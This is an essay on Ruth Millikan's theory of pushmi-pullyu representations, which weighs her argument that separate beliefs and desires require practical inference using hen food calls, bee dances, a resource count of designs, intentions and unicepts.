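# Practical inference and the separation of beliefs from desires in Millikan's theory of representation

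## Representations that describe, direct, or do both

Practical inference is reasoning that settles what to do. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet combines the two and goes to the closet. The want and the belief are separate states, and the person could have either without the other. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argued that the simplest representations describe the world and direct behaviour at once, without separate parts for each. She named them after the animal with a head at each end in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. On her view, separate beliefs and desires are later and more demanding, because a creature has no use for either until it can combine them in practical inference.

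In this theory, a representation is a state that one system produces and another uses, and that can be incorrect or unsatisfied.

### Anscombe's list

Millikan starts from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his record, while the shopper fixes it by changing what is in his basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in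 "direction of fit".

Millikan uses the example of a single list, which could serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. How the list is used determines what is at fault when the list and the bag's contents do not match. A *descriptive* representation, such as a belief, describes how things are, and it is at fault when the world does not match it. A *directive* representation, such as a desire, represents what is to be done. When the world does not match it, the fault lies with the world, or with whoever had the job of changing it. Belief and desire are the standard examples of the two kinds.

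### Function, use and error

It is harder to find fault with a state inside a bee than with a shopper or a detective, who have purposes and can notice their mistakes. Millikan therefore needs a standard of success and failure that does not depend on anybody's intentions, and she takes it from biology. The *proper function* of a type of thing is, roughly, what earlier items of that type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but only the pumping explains why animals still grow hearts, so pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is a side effect.

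An item can have a function it rarely performs. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of an eye. Protecting the eye is still its function, because the occasional successes explain why the reflex spread. An item can even have a function it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a defective pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin, even though secreting it is the gland's function.

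The history behind a function need not be genetic. Millikan also gives proper functions to words and grammatical forms. Speakers keep using them because of their effects on hearers, and hearers keep responding in the standard ways because they benefit often enough. Other philosophers hold that learning or conditioning can confer functions, though they disagree about how far to extend the notion.

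In Millikan's theory, a new state can have a function even though it has no history of its own, because it can be a stage in a process that has that function. Her example is the chameleon. The mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings and so hiding it from predators. When a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has sat on before, the resulting pattern is new, but it still has the function of hiding the animal. In the same way, someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps can have a function even if nobody has believed it before.

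The *producer* is the system that makes the representation, and the *consumer* is the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Both can also be parts of one animal, as when the visual system produces a state that the motor system uses.

The consumer matters most for descriptive content. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), if a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps a monkey to survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents that an eagle is overhead.

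Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help its owner stay dry, in the way such beliefs normally help, only if the umbrella is there. The umbrella must also be there for the owner to work out correctly, and not by accident, whether Susan has returned it.

A directive representation, which Millikan compares to a blueprint, has the proper function of guiding its user to produce some result, and that result is its content. Perhaps most desires never come true, and some, like the desire to square the circle, never could. This is no more a problem for the theory than the wasted blinks were. The systems that make and use desires have lasted because they sometimes brought about the desired result and that result did some good.

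The two accounts are asymmetric. A directive representation has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction, but a descriptive one does not have the function of making itself true. Instead, its user needs it to be true in order to do some further job. This asymmetry is arguably a strength. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that "direction of fit" is a hopeless idea because it treats belief and desire as a single relation to the world read in opposite orders, when the two also differ in other ways. Frost also denies that Anscombe held any such theory. Millikan borrows Anscombe's example, but her definitions do not depend on the symmetry Frost criticizes.

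Both kinds of representation can go wrong. A directive representation is unsatisfied when its user fails to bring about the result, and a descriptive one is false when the condition its user needs does not hold. Suppose that vervets are so jumpy that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The call still means eagle, because looking up at a cloud does a monkey no good, so most of the calls are false. On a crude theory, on which a signal represents whatever causes it, the call would instead mean something like "eagle or cloud or aeroplane", and no call could ever be mistaken. An action can also succeed when the belief behind it is false. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream was false and did not perform its function.

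Philosophers have long disputed how precise these contents are. A frog will snap at almost any small, dark, moving thing. Millikan holds that the state behind the snap represents frog food, since ancestral frogs gained from snapping only when they caught some. But they also needed oxygen and gravity, and it helped if the fly was not infected and no crow was nearby, which raises the question of whether the state represents these conditions too. Millikan can reply that content includes only what normally varies with the representation. This excludes oxygen and gravity, but it is less clear that it excludes the fly's being uninfected. The dispute matters little for the distinction between describing and directing, because the frog's prey-catching system does one thing with the state whether it represents food or dark specks.

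### The hen's food call

On Millikan's account, a representation's content is always descriptive or directive. There is no neutral content to which an attitude is then added. One representation can therefore have two contents, one for each role. Her main example is the call a hen gives her chicks when she finds food.

The hen's call has the function of bringing the chicks to the food so that they eat, and Millikan puts this directive content as "come here now and eat!" Coming to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is, so the call also has the descriptive content "here's food now". If there is grain by the hen but a fence in the chick's way, the description is true and the direction goes unsatisfied. If the hen calls over bare earth, the description is false, and a chick that comes as directed still cannot eat.

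Millikan assumes that the hen's call is wired more or less directly to the chick's behaviour. The call varies with the location of the food, and the chick's path varies with the call, so the chick goes where the hen finds food. She assumes that the chick does not first form a belief that there is food over there and then combine it with a desire to eat. No such inference is needed, because the call itself leads the chick from the state of the world to the right action.

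This is also why the call is more than a description and a direction joined by "and". Anyone who accepts a conjunction can use either half alone. A chick that could take the call apart might store the fact about the grain for tomorrow, or use it to avoid a rival that likes grain. Millikan's chick can do neither. It has a single response to a single signal, and the two contents are two ways of accounting for that response's success. (Some critics suspect that by this standard every representation would turn out to have both contents.)

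Edgar, Held and colleagues (2016) review research on real chickens in *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare*, and much of it fits Millikan's account. Hens call more for foods they prefer, and chicks peck faster when the calls come faster, which is the sort of matching between world and behaviour that she describes. Hens also stop calling once the chicks have come over and begun to feed, as one would expect if the call's purpose is to make them come and eat.

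Edgar and colleagues also report that the hen's feeding display, which combines the calls with pecking, helps chicks learn what is good to eat. This finding is harder to reconcile with Millikan's assumption that evolution selected the call only for bringing chicks to eat. If promoting this learning is part of the call's function, the call helps with the chick's later meals as well as the current one. Millikan's account needs only small changes if all that changes is the chick's pecking habits, but it fails if the chick stores information about food.

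A hen's ordinary clucks attract chicks immediately, whereas food calls attract them only after they have pecked at food and swallowed it. This does not refute Millikan, because a learned response can be just as direct as an innate one, but the chick may instead have learned to expect food. *Chicken food calls are functionally referential* reports that isolated adult hens looked down as if about to feed when they heard recorded food calls, but not when they heard alarm calls or contact calls. Either an expectation of food or a direct link from the call to the first stage of feeding would produce that movement, so playback experiments do not decide the matter.

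Millikan acknowledges that she is assuming the direct link. If chicks turn out to draw inferences from the call, her example will be wrong, but her definition will not be affected.

### The honeybee's dance

Millikan's second example is the honeybee dance. A forager that has found good food more than about a hundred metres away returns to the hive and dances. As *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* explains, the length of the waggling run conveys the distance to the food, and the run's angle from the vertical corresponds to the food's direction relative to the sun. The dance both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees that follow it to fly there.

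The bee may be less simple than the chick. Millikan mentions evidence that bees have an inner map of their surroundings, and that the dance first leads a bee to mark the nectar's position on it. This mark looks like a description that comes between the dance and the flight. Millikan holds that the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly to that spot and collect nectar. If the dance's only immediate function is to produce such a mark, the dance is one as well. Whether the bee has purely descriptive representations therefore depends on the range of uses it has for what is on its map, not just on its having a map.

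Whether real bees meet the condition is uncertain. Millikan notes a report that bees ignore a dance that points to a place where they have previously encountered a large body of water, so they seem to check the dance against other stored information. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees retrieve memories of the landscape while they follow a dance, and expect to meet the landmarks they remember. This evidence suggests that bees' other memories have more than one use, but Millikan's condition, as she states it, covers only the nectar mark, and the evidence does not show that bees use that mark for anything except flying to the nectar.

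Simple signals of this kind evidently work well. Millikan expects that beliefs, which are dedicated to facts, and desires, which are dedicated to goals, evolved later, because organisms often grow more complex by turning multipurpose structures into specialised ones. This gives the order in which they evolved but doesn't explain why the call's two roles would be split between separate states. On the face of it, splitting them could lead a creature to starve. A chick that registered the grain but had nothing to move it towards grain would stay where it was, and so would a chick that had an urge to eat but no indication of where the food was.

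## Millikan's argument that separate beliefs and desires need practical inference

The two starving chicks cannot combine their states. A chick that had both the information about the grain and the urge to eat, and could combine them, would walk to the grain. Millikan generalises the point to all *pure* representations, those that only describe or only direct.

### The 1995 argument

The argument takes up only a few sentences of *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. With one unstated premise filled in, it goes like this:

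1. A purely descriptive representation is useless in the end unless it can combine with a representation of a goal.
2. A purely directive representation is useless unless it can combine with representations of facts.
3. (Unstated) To combine facts with goals, and so settle what to do, is to make a practical inference.
4. So an animal can use pure representations only if it already has a capacity for practical inference.

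The words "in the end" matter in premise 1. Many people know the capital of Mongolia and will never act on that knowledge. Beliefs also combine with other beliefs before they combine with any desire, as when someone infers from the umbrella in the closet that Susan has returned it. Millikan can accept all this. She argues that if no belief ever combined with a goal, directly or through other beliefs, then beliefs would make no difference to what anyone did. They would have no effects that could explain why creatures kept forming them, and so, on her theory, they would have no function.

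Premise 2 is less secure. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan writes that human desires are as impotent without beliefs about how to fulfil them as beliefs are without desires. That is true of a desire to visit Paris, but less clearly true of thirst. A thirsty animal that wanders about will come across water more often than one that sits still, even if it has no idea where the water is. In *Some Different Ways to Think* (2008), Millikan describes aimless wandering as the simplest way for an animal to reach a position from which it can act. The animal still has to respond to the water it finds, but it needs only an ordinary pushmi-pullyu state to do that. So the premise is plausible for directives that specify a particular result in some detail, but doubtful for a bare urge.

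The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Millikan writes of "mediate" inference, an old term in logic for an inference from two premises that share a term. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air, and "mammals" is the shared or middle term. *Some Different Ways to Think* applies the idea to action: two representations jointly guide an animal because both concern the same thing, such as the same place. This requires more than two states having a joint effect, since a microwave oven runs only if the door is shut and someone has pressed the button, yet it infers nothing. If representations of a fact and a goal can produce action together in the same way, premise 3 is false, and the argument shows only that an animal with pure representations needs some way of combining them.

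The premises also don't justify the word "already" in the conclusion. They imply that an animal must be able to make inferences by the time it uses pure representations, but not that it must have this ability earlier.

### Priority, necessity and pressure

Three claims about how beliefs and desires evolved are easily confused. The *priority* claim is that pushmi-pullyu representations came before pure ones. The *necessity* claim is that an animal cannot use pure representations without practical inference. The *pressure* claim is that pure representations evolved because of the benefits of practical inference.

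The necessity claim is the conclusion of the 1995 argument. The same paper supports the priority claim on further grounds. Millikan thinks that storing information with no immediate use, and representing goals one does not yet know how to reach, must be more advanced than using simple pushmi-pullyu states. That alone does not settle which came first, because simpler things sometimes evolve later, as when tapeworms lost the gut their ancestors had. So she also relies on evolution's tendency to turn multipurpose structures into specialised ones.

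This is fairly weak evidence, because evolution also keeps many multipurpose structures, such as limbs. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, David Spurrett imagines an animal with a separate appendage for each thing it does, such as drinking or scratching its head. Such an animal would be much larger than a real one and would carry parts it hardly ever used. The example shows that specialisation has disadvantages and that evolution does not always favour it, though Spurrett does not direct it at Millikan's premise. Whether evolution favours splitting a pushmi-pullyu state depends on what the animal gains by the split.

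In the 1995 paper, Millikan does not make the pressure claim, which is that beliefs evolved because of the gain from practical inference. Inference could be necessary for using beliefs without being the reason they evolved. She comes closest to the pressure claim in *Some Different Ways to Think*, where she writes that practical inference has to reassemble facts and goals once they are separate, and that the result "can be a huge gain in flexibility of action". Such a gain could well have driven the separation, but she does not say that it did, and her account of how pure descriptions began appeals to something else.

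Millikan's account starts with an animal that eats both mice and frogs. It would waste resources if it had one set of eyes for mice and another for frogs, so it does better with a single visual system that serves as many of its purposes as possible. But the more purposes the system serves, the less its states are tied to any one action. A system that can pick out mice, frogs, snakes and members of the animal's own species also takes in enough information to pick out almost any small object, including ones the animal has no use for yet. If the animal can then experiment with this surplus information, it has representations of facts with no fixed use, and Millikan counts these as purely descriptive.

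In this paper, Millikan says that facts enter before inference. This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 argument. If an animal can use pure descriptions before it can infer, then using them does not require inference. The two papers are compatible only if the animal's inference-free experiments do not count as use, which seems arbitrary. It is better to give up premise 3 and allow that hunger or fear can, without inference, select a use for what the animal sees.

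### The cost of three designs

A small count shows when it would pay to separate facts from goals. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Millikan.

Imagine an animal that lives among ten landmarks and has four needs: water, food, shelter and salt. It can meet each need at only one place. Wherever it is and whatever it needs, it has to set off in the right direction.

In the direct design, the animal has a separate link for every pairing of landmark and need. If it is thirsty at the oak, it goes north, and if it is hungry there, it goes east. With ten landmarks and four needs, the animal requires 40 links.

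In the split design, the animal has one record of each landmark's position and, for each need, one record of the position where it can meet that need. This takes only 14 records, but they are useless to the animal, because neither a record of where the oak is nor a record of where the water is shows which way to walk.

The combining design adds a mechanism to these 14 records. It takes the positions of the animal's current landmark and of whatever the animal needs, and sends the animal straight from the first to the second. Suppose this mechanism requires as many resources as 20 links, however many records it works on. The total is then 34, which is less than 40.

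With ten landmarks, the costs for different numbers of needs are as follows:

| Needs | Direct design | Split design (produces no useful action) | Combining design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 30 | 13 | 33 |
| 4 | 40 | 14 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 6 | 60 | 16 | 36 |

Once the animal has four needs, the combining design uses the fewest resources of the designs that work. With *m* landmarks, *n* needs and a combiner that uses *c* units of resources, the direct design uses *mn* units and the combining design uses *m* + *n* + *c*. The combining design uses fewer when (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) is greater than *c* + 1. For an animal with a single need, the left-hand side is zero, so the combiner never saves resources, however many landmarks there are. With two needs and a combiner that uses 20 units, it takes 23 landmarks for the combining design to use fewer.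 A complicated environment therefore makes the combiner worthwhile only if the animal also wants several different things.

The difference is larger when the animal's surroundings or needs change. If the stream dries up and the animal finds a pond somewhere else, the direct design has to replace ten links, one for each landmark, while the combining design has to replace one record. Adding a fifth need requires ten new links in the direct design but only one new record in the combining design. This matters most to an animal that has to learn its way around, since it may make a mistake in learning each link.

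The count leaves out, among other things, how long the combiner takes and how often it goes wrong. It also depends on the fact that two positions fix the direction from one to the other. If the right response to each pairing were arbitrary, no general rule could work it out, and the combiner would need its own table of 40 entries. So the saving exists only where the answers to many questions follow from a few facts. Within those limits, the count makes the pressure claim plausible for animals with several goals. It does not show that any real animal evolved beliefs and desires for this reason, and the split design's column suggests a difficulty in explaining how one could have.

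### The circularity worry

An animal with the direct design cannot move to the combining design by splitting its stores first, because without a combiner it would do nothing useful and die. It seems that it cannot start with the combiner either, because it would have nothing to combine. Pure representations need inference, which apparently needs them as premises.

Spurrett discusses a version of this worry. Neither a belief nor a desire achieves anything alone, which suggests that the two had to evolve together if they evolved at all. But Spurrett warns against concluding this too quickly, because inventions can come in a surprising order. Someone patented a process for keeping food in tin cans more than four decades before there was a general-purpose can opener, and people opened the cans with a hammer and chisel. Mutual dependence is a problem for evolution only if there is no series of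 small steps leading to it, each useful when it arises.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, complains that defenders of pushmi-pullyu states do not say what mechanism separates describing from directing. This is a fair criticism of the 1995 paper, which offers only the general tendency towards specialisation as an explanation. *Some Different Ways to Think* gives a better answer because, besides the economical visual system, it describes several modest changes that could lead from pushmi-pullyu states towards beliefs and desires.

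One of these changes happens in young rats. For its first few days, a rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks even when it is not hungry, much as a full frog will still snap at a fly. A few days later, the pup sucks only when it is hungry. Millikan takes its hunger signal to be a pushmi-pullyu state, which both indicates that the pup is short of food and directs it to get some. The signal cannot get the pup fed unless there is a nipple to find, and the state that registers the nipple no longer makes the pup suck unless it is also hungry.

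The pup now needs two states, hunger and perception of the nipple, to work together before it sucks. This required only a connection that lets hunger switch the sucking response on and off. The connection is immediately useful because the pup stops sucking when it doesn't need milk. It is also a clear case of the kind of combination found in the microwave, because the pup does not need to identify a common subject in the two states.

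But this change does not produce a pure description. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, explains that an animal in this position may fail to act on what it perceives, but cannot use the same state to do anything else. Artiga gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. On Millikan's view, the rat's state is still a pushmi-pullyu state. The direct design in the count above consists of responses like the rat's. For example, "At the oak and thirsty, go north" is a response to the oak that thirst switches on.

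Danón describes a further step, in which one object offers an animal several possible actions. Chimpanzees use leaves to soak up water, to wipe themselves or to sit on, depending on their motives and circumstances. Danón still counts the states behind this behaviour as a complex kind of pushmi-pullyu representation, partly because the chimpanzee may be unable to recombine their elements freely. It may see a leaf as something to sit on and a stone as a hammer, but be unable to think of the leaf as a hammer. For Millikan, a state becomes purely descriptive when nothing settles its uses in advance. There is no sharp line between having five uses and having an open-ended number, which is what we should expect if the change is gradual.

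The directive side may have its own first step toward separation. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan holds in her 2004 book that separation begins when an animal represents the goal state of its action, the state that would count as success. Animals that cannot do this may keep repeating a routine to no effect, as *Sphex* wasps do. An animal that can tell when it has succeeded is able to stop, which is useful even if it never draws an inference.

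Another small change is to block an action without blocking the state that normally produces it. Millikan cites evidence from the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement and making it partly involve the same brain area. Jeannerod suggests that people imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways. If so, a state that used to trigger an action could become a picture of a possible action with little new machinery. Blocking alone doesn't benefit the animal, but Millikan describes a simple use for such pictures. The animal thinks ahead to what will happen if it acts on what it sees, and the expected outcome either attracts or deters it. This assumes that the animal can represent what its action leads to, so the change is a little larger than it looks.

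Animals need some way of blocking actions in any case. Spurrett points out that an animal with many pushmi-pullyu states will sometimes have two that require the same limbs for incompatible actions, such as approaching something and sitting down to scratch. A crude mechanism can be enough to block an action. Giant sea slugs eat nearly any animal matter they meet, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but a slug laying its own eggs releases a hormone that inhibits its mouth movements, so it needs no beliefs about its offspring to avoid eating them.

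Spurrett thinks that an animal with many options does better if it ranks them by expected value. These rankings, which Spurrett calls preferences, could have evolved before anything like belief. The main evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and reward. In one common version, the program compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected and uses the difference to adjust what it does in each state that it can detect. It has no model of what leads to what, yet it can come close to the best solution for some problems. Spurrett notes that dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to carry a similar error signal. They respond to an unexpected sign that a reward is coming, but not to the arrival of an expected reward. Spurrett also acknowledges reasons for caution. For example, a program that learns chess this way is usually given the exact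 state of the board, while no animal gets such complete information about its situation.

If preferences are desires, then desires can be useful without beliefs, and premise 2 of Millikan's argument is false. But it isn't clear that preferences are desires in her sense, because a ranking of actions for each detected state does not represent a goal that the animal could pursue in some new way. Such a ranking is closer to the direct design with a strength attached to each link. Spurrett also claims only that preferences could have come first, not that they did. Spurrett's account is more useful for the circularity worry, because it shows that a mechanism for weighing one directive against another can be useful before there are any beliefs.

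The remaining route uses chains of pushmi-pullyu states. When a baby feels a touch on its cheek, it turns towards the touch. This makes it more likely to feel a nipple on its mouth, which sets off sucking. Each response puts the baby where it is likely to meet the cue for the next one. Millikan thinks that long, branching chains of this kind could make an animal's behaviour very flexible, although we would naturally say that the animal did not think. She mentions a story, which she says is largely apocryphal, about snakes that can chase a mouse only by sight, strike it only by its warmth and swallow it only by its smell. Such a snake would never register the mouse as a single thing.

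The more an animal can do with chains, the less it needs beliefs and desires, which weakens the pressure claim, but chains have a limit. Suppose an animal remembers the paths it has taken, and wanting to go home makes it follow whichever remembered path leads there most quickly. It can get home from any place on those paths, but it cannot reliably take a short cut, because it has stored only the order in which it came to places and not their relative positions. For short cuts it needs a map, like the records of positions in the combining design.

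A map can guide an animal only if the animal recognises the place it now perceives as a place on the map. The map and the perception together then give it a direction. Because they share a middle term, the place, Millikan calls joining them a practical inference. She is willing to conclude that bees make such inferences.

This suggests the best way out of the circle, though Millikan does not spell it out. In 1995 she held that the nectar mark on a bee's map is a pushmi-pullyu state if the bee uses it only to fly to the nectar. But to fly there, the bee must combine the mark with a perception of its own location. By her own standards, then, an animal can draw a practical inference from a premise that is still a pushmi-pullyu state. Practical inference can therefore come before pure descriptions, which can develop as the animal finds further uses for what is on its map. The ability to recognise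 places need not be new at that stage either, since an animal that follows remembered paths already depends on it.

So inference does not need pure premises, which is enough to break the circle. Pure descriptions may not need inference either, if hunger can select a use for a description without it. This second possibility is a bigger problem for Millikan, because it would reduce her necessity claim to the claim that pure representations need some means of combination. Philosophers who trace pure descriptions to flexible use rather than inference can accept that weaker claim. Her argument keeps its full strength where an animal has to work out an action for which it has no ready-made response, as when it takes a short cut.

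### Why intentions stay undivided

Humans have separate beliefs and desires, but Millikan does not think that all human thought is divided this way. She says that where a pushmi-pullyu state would serve a purpose at least as well as separate states, the first hypothesis should be that it still does. Her main example is intention. A person forms an intention by combining beliefs with desires in practical inference, and she suggests that this intention is probably a pushmi-pullyu state.

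Suppose Anna wants to see her brother, believes he will be at home on Friday, and forms an intention to take the train that evening. The intention directs her to go to the station. It also represents where she will be that evening, so she turns down an invitation to dinner.

Millikan thinks that how intention relates to belief is a question about biology rather than about the concept of intention. The question arises because philosophers commonly assume that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. If belief and desire are the only basic kinds of state, Anna's intention may then seem to need both a desire-like part and a belief-like part. On Millikan's account, Anna's brain already contains a representation of what she is definitely going to do, because it needs one to guide her action. She also needs to take this settled future into account when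 she decides what else to do. A second copy would waste space and require extra mechanisms, so it is better to reuse the first as a description.

The hen's food call describes one thing and directs another, but Anna's intention describes and directs the same thing, that she take the train on Friday. The call also makes behaviour vary with the world, whereas an intention makes the future a person expects vary with her goals. For example, if Anna decides to drive, she expects to be on the road.

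Millikan finds intentions in language too. When an officer tells a soldier "You will report at six", the sentence has the grammatical form of a statement, but Millikan thinks its function is to give the soldier an intention directly, without first giving him a desire and leaving him to work out what to do about it.

The argument that intentions are pushmi-pullyu states depends on a link between intending to do something and believing that one will do it, and this link seems to have exceptions. A runner can intend to finish a marathon while doubting that she will, and she would be unwise to plan her evening around finishing. Millikan could reply that her account covers only what a person is definitely going to do, which excludes the runner's state. But then some of what people ordinarily call intentions will not be pushmi-pullyu states.

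Anna's ability to turn down the dinner is also puzzling. She seems to use her intention purely as a description, and the food call differed from a conjunction because the chick could not use it that way. The intention's single content helps explain this. The system that guides Anna's action and the system that makes her plans both use the whole representation, so she does not detach one half of it and leave the other behind. If this is right, her planning is another case of inference from a premise that is not pure.

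Millikan's reasoning about intentions is consistent with her premise about specialisation, although she expects evolution to have kept one structure for two jobs because that takes fewer resources. Specialisation is only a tendency, and the count of designs suggests why intentions would be an exception. Representing the oak's position separately from the need for water is useful because the animal can then combine each with many other things. Splitting Anna's intention would only produce a second copy of the same content, and she could do nothing with two copies that she cannot already do with one.

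## Where Millikan draws the line between animal and human thought

Millikan has always held that humans have separate beliefs and desires, but her view of other animals has shifted. In the 1990s she thought that an animal with versatile eyesight could have pure descriptions, and that bees could draw practical inferences. In September 2025 she suggested that humans may be the only animals that know facts at all. If that is right, and other animals can still reason about what to do, then having beliefs takes more than practical inference. (The earlier views come from Millikan's *Some Different Ways to Think*, which went online in 2008, although its examples and references date it to about 1997.)

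### Steps towards separate facts and goals

Millikan gave a fuller account of the change in her book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), which Raiskums (2005), in *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, summarises chapter by chapter. It begins with animals that cannot use parts of their representations separately. Such an animal may carry out a long routine perfectly, but it cannot break the routine into segments and recombine them when circumstances change.

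Recombination becomes possible as representations acquire distinct parts. One part might identify an *affordance*, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's word for an opportunity for action that an animal perceives, such as a branch it can climb. Another might show where the animal is in relation to the branch. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, some evidence for this division is that vertebrates have separate visual pathways for describing things and for guiding movement.

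A harder step is to represent objects apart from the animal's own position. In the earlier essay, Millikan imagines a frog called Kermit with a round pebble in front of him. Kermit's state can vary with the pebble's shape and direction, but every variation concerns where something is in relation to him. He cannot represent where the pebble is in relation to the pond. Raiskums reports that in the 2004 book Millikan argues that an animal needs both kinds of representation and has to coordinate them. Stored knowledge extends what the animal can perceive. The animal may have a map of its territory and a record of which events tend to follow which, and Millikan regards both as "semifactual".

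Millikan thinks an animal has a goal in view only if it uses its representation of the future to adjust what it is doing. Predicting where a habit will take it, as a commuter knows where the usual bus ends up, is not enough. She also thinks an animal's needs and surroundings prime its nervous system to notice some things more readily than others. The animal then pieces together fragments of past experience until they form a complete path to the goal.

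Danón names the early stages. A frog's snap comes from a "pure" pushmi-pullyu state, one that automatically triggers a fixed response. The older rat pup has a "pushmi-possible-pullyu" state, which directs it only when it is hungry, and the chimpanzee with several uses for a leaf has a "pushmi-multiple-pullyu" state. Danón calls states that only describe or only direct "detached".

It isn't clear how far Millikan thought animals had separated beliefs from desires. According to Raiskums, she describes an animal's perceptions of objects as pure fact representations once they are available for new purposes. According to the lecture notes, however, she speculated that all nonhuman representations may be pushmi-pullyu representations. The two claims may rely on different standards of purity. Suppose an animal's map shows a berry bush, which the animal could eat from, hide in or steer by. The entry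 has no single fixed use, so it seems to describe without directing. Yet the animal records berry bushes only because such things have been useful to it or its ancestors. In her later work, Millikan puts increasing weight on this past usefulness.

### Trial and error in the head

The philosopher Alison Springle, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, quotes Millikan's view that practical reasoning "is not like a proof but like a search for a proof". The reasoner starts with something she would like to have done and tries to construct a way of getting there, mostly by trial and error. On this account, being rational means being able to make the trials and errors in one's head. In "Styles of Rationality" (2006), Millikan rejects the traditional picture, which goes back to Aristotle, that practical reasoning looks like a proof in which the premises state a goal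 and some facts, and the action follows.

*Some Different Ways to Think* helps explain why reasoning would take this form. A bee that knows where it is and where the hive is can get the direction to the hive straight from its map, because physical space has a fixed geometry. Causes and effects have no such geometry. Any action may lead to several outcomes, each of which may lead to several more, and no calculation gives the "direction" of a goal such as being under shelter. So Millikan thinks that an animal that plans through causes has to imagine one chain of events after another until it finds one that ends at the goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls animals that can do this "Popperian creatures", after Karl Popper's remark that humans can let their hypotheses die in their stead.

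Millikan distinguishes two forms of this ability. One works within perception, which shows an animal where there are things to climb, eat or hide behind. A cat that wants to reach a high shelf might look at the chair, then at the table, and jump only when it has found a route. Millikan speculates that some nonhuman animals can reason like this. The other form, which she thinks may be unique to humans, works on facts the thinker cannot perceive. It requires the thinker to notice when representations of such facts contradict each other and to correct them in thought.

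The cat's search seems to be a practical inference even by Millikan's strict standard, which requires the premises to share a middle term. The jump to the chair ends where the jump to the shelf begins, and the cat has to identify the chair as the same thing in both. But the cat need not represent the chair as anything more than something to jump onto and off. If it doesn't, it reasons from affordances to an action without any purely descriptive premise.

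### Practical and theoretical unicepts

By 2012 Millikan had come to place the main difference between humans and other animals, a difference in kind, in the information that humans can reason with rather than in reasoning itself. In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan (2012) points out that people drive, hoe the garden and get dinner with little or no reasoning. They picture a goal and follow one affordance after another, much as she thinks the higher animals do. Humans also plan much further ahead and sometimes attempt something quite new, but she suspects that this is a difference of degree, though a very large one.

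Millikan explains this with a dog, Rover, and a person, Bret, who live in the same house. Rover can recognise Bret from the front or the back, near or far, standing or lying down, and by voice, smell or touch. Bret's human housemate can do much the same, and may also recognise Bret's signature. Millikan calls such an ability a *unicept*. It allows an animal or person to take in many different sensory signs as signs of one thing, and so to combine what they learn about that thing on different occasions. Without one, Rover could not apply anything he learned about Bret yesterday to Bret today.

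She later refined the term. According to Bar-On's *Summary Notes*, a guide to Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017), the mechanism that does the recognising is a "unitracker", and the unicept is the element of thought to which it feeds information. A unicept that connects with other unicepts can form part of a belief, while one that connects with dispositions to act forms part of a representation of an affordance. An animal could therefore identify an object extremely well but have no beliefs about it.

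Recognition can go wrong, so evolution or learning needs evidence of when it has gone right. For Rover, that evidence comes from action. Cats may run up a tree or turn and scratch him, while rabbits may dive into the brush. If he treats cats and rabbits differently and his actions succeed, he is probably telling them apart. He can also follow a moving object with his eyes and head. Because his brain treats whatever he tracks continuously as one thing, he can learn how it looks from different distances and in different light. A unicept that owes its accuracy to success in action is a *practical* unicept, and an animal can have one only for things it has to deal with.

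People also want to know what Napoleon did after Elba, how tall various mountains are and why the sky is blue. They may never act on the answers, so success in action cannot show that they have identified the right mountain or man. Millikan calls the abilities behind this kind of knowledge *theoretical* unicepts, and she thinks only humans have them.

### How negation reveals mistakes

Something else has to keep theoretical unicepts accurate, and Millikan thinks it is negation. She contrasts human thought with the honeybee dance. Different dances indicate nectar in different places, but no dance indicates that a place has none. Two dances that point to different places do not conflict, because there may be nectar at both. A bee that doesn't dance about a place is not reporting that it is empty, either. So bees cannot tell from the dances alone that one dance is wrong, and a bee has to fly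 to the place to find out.

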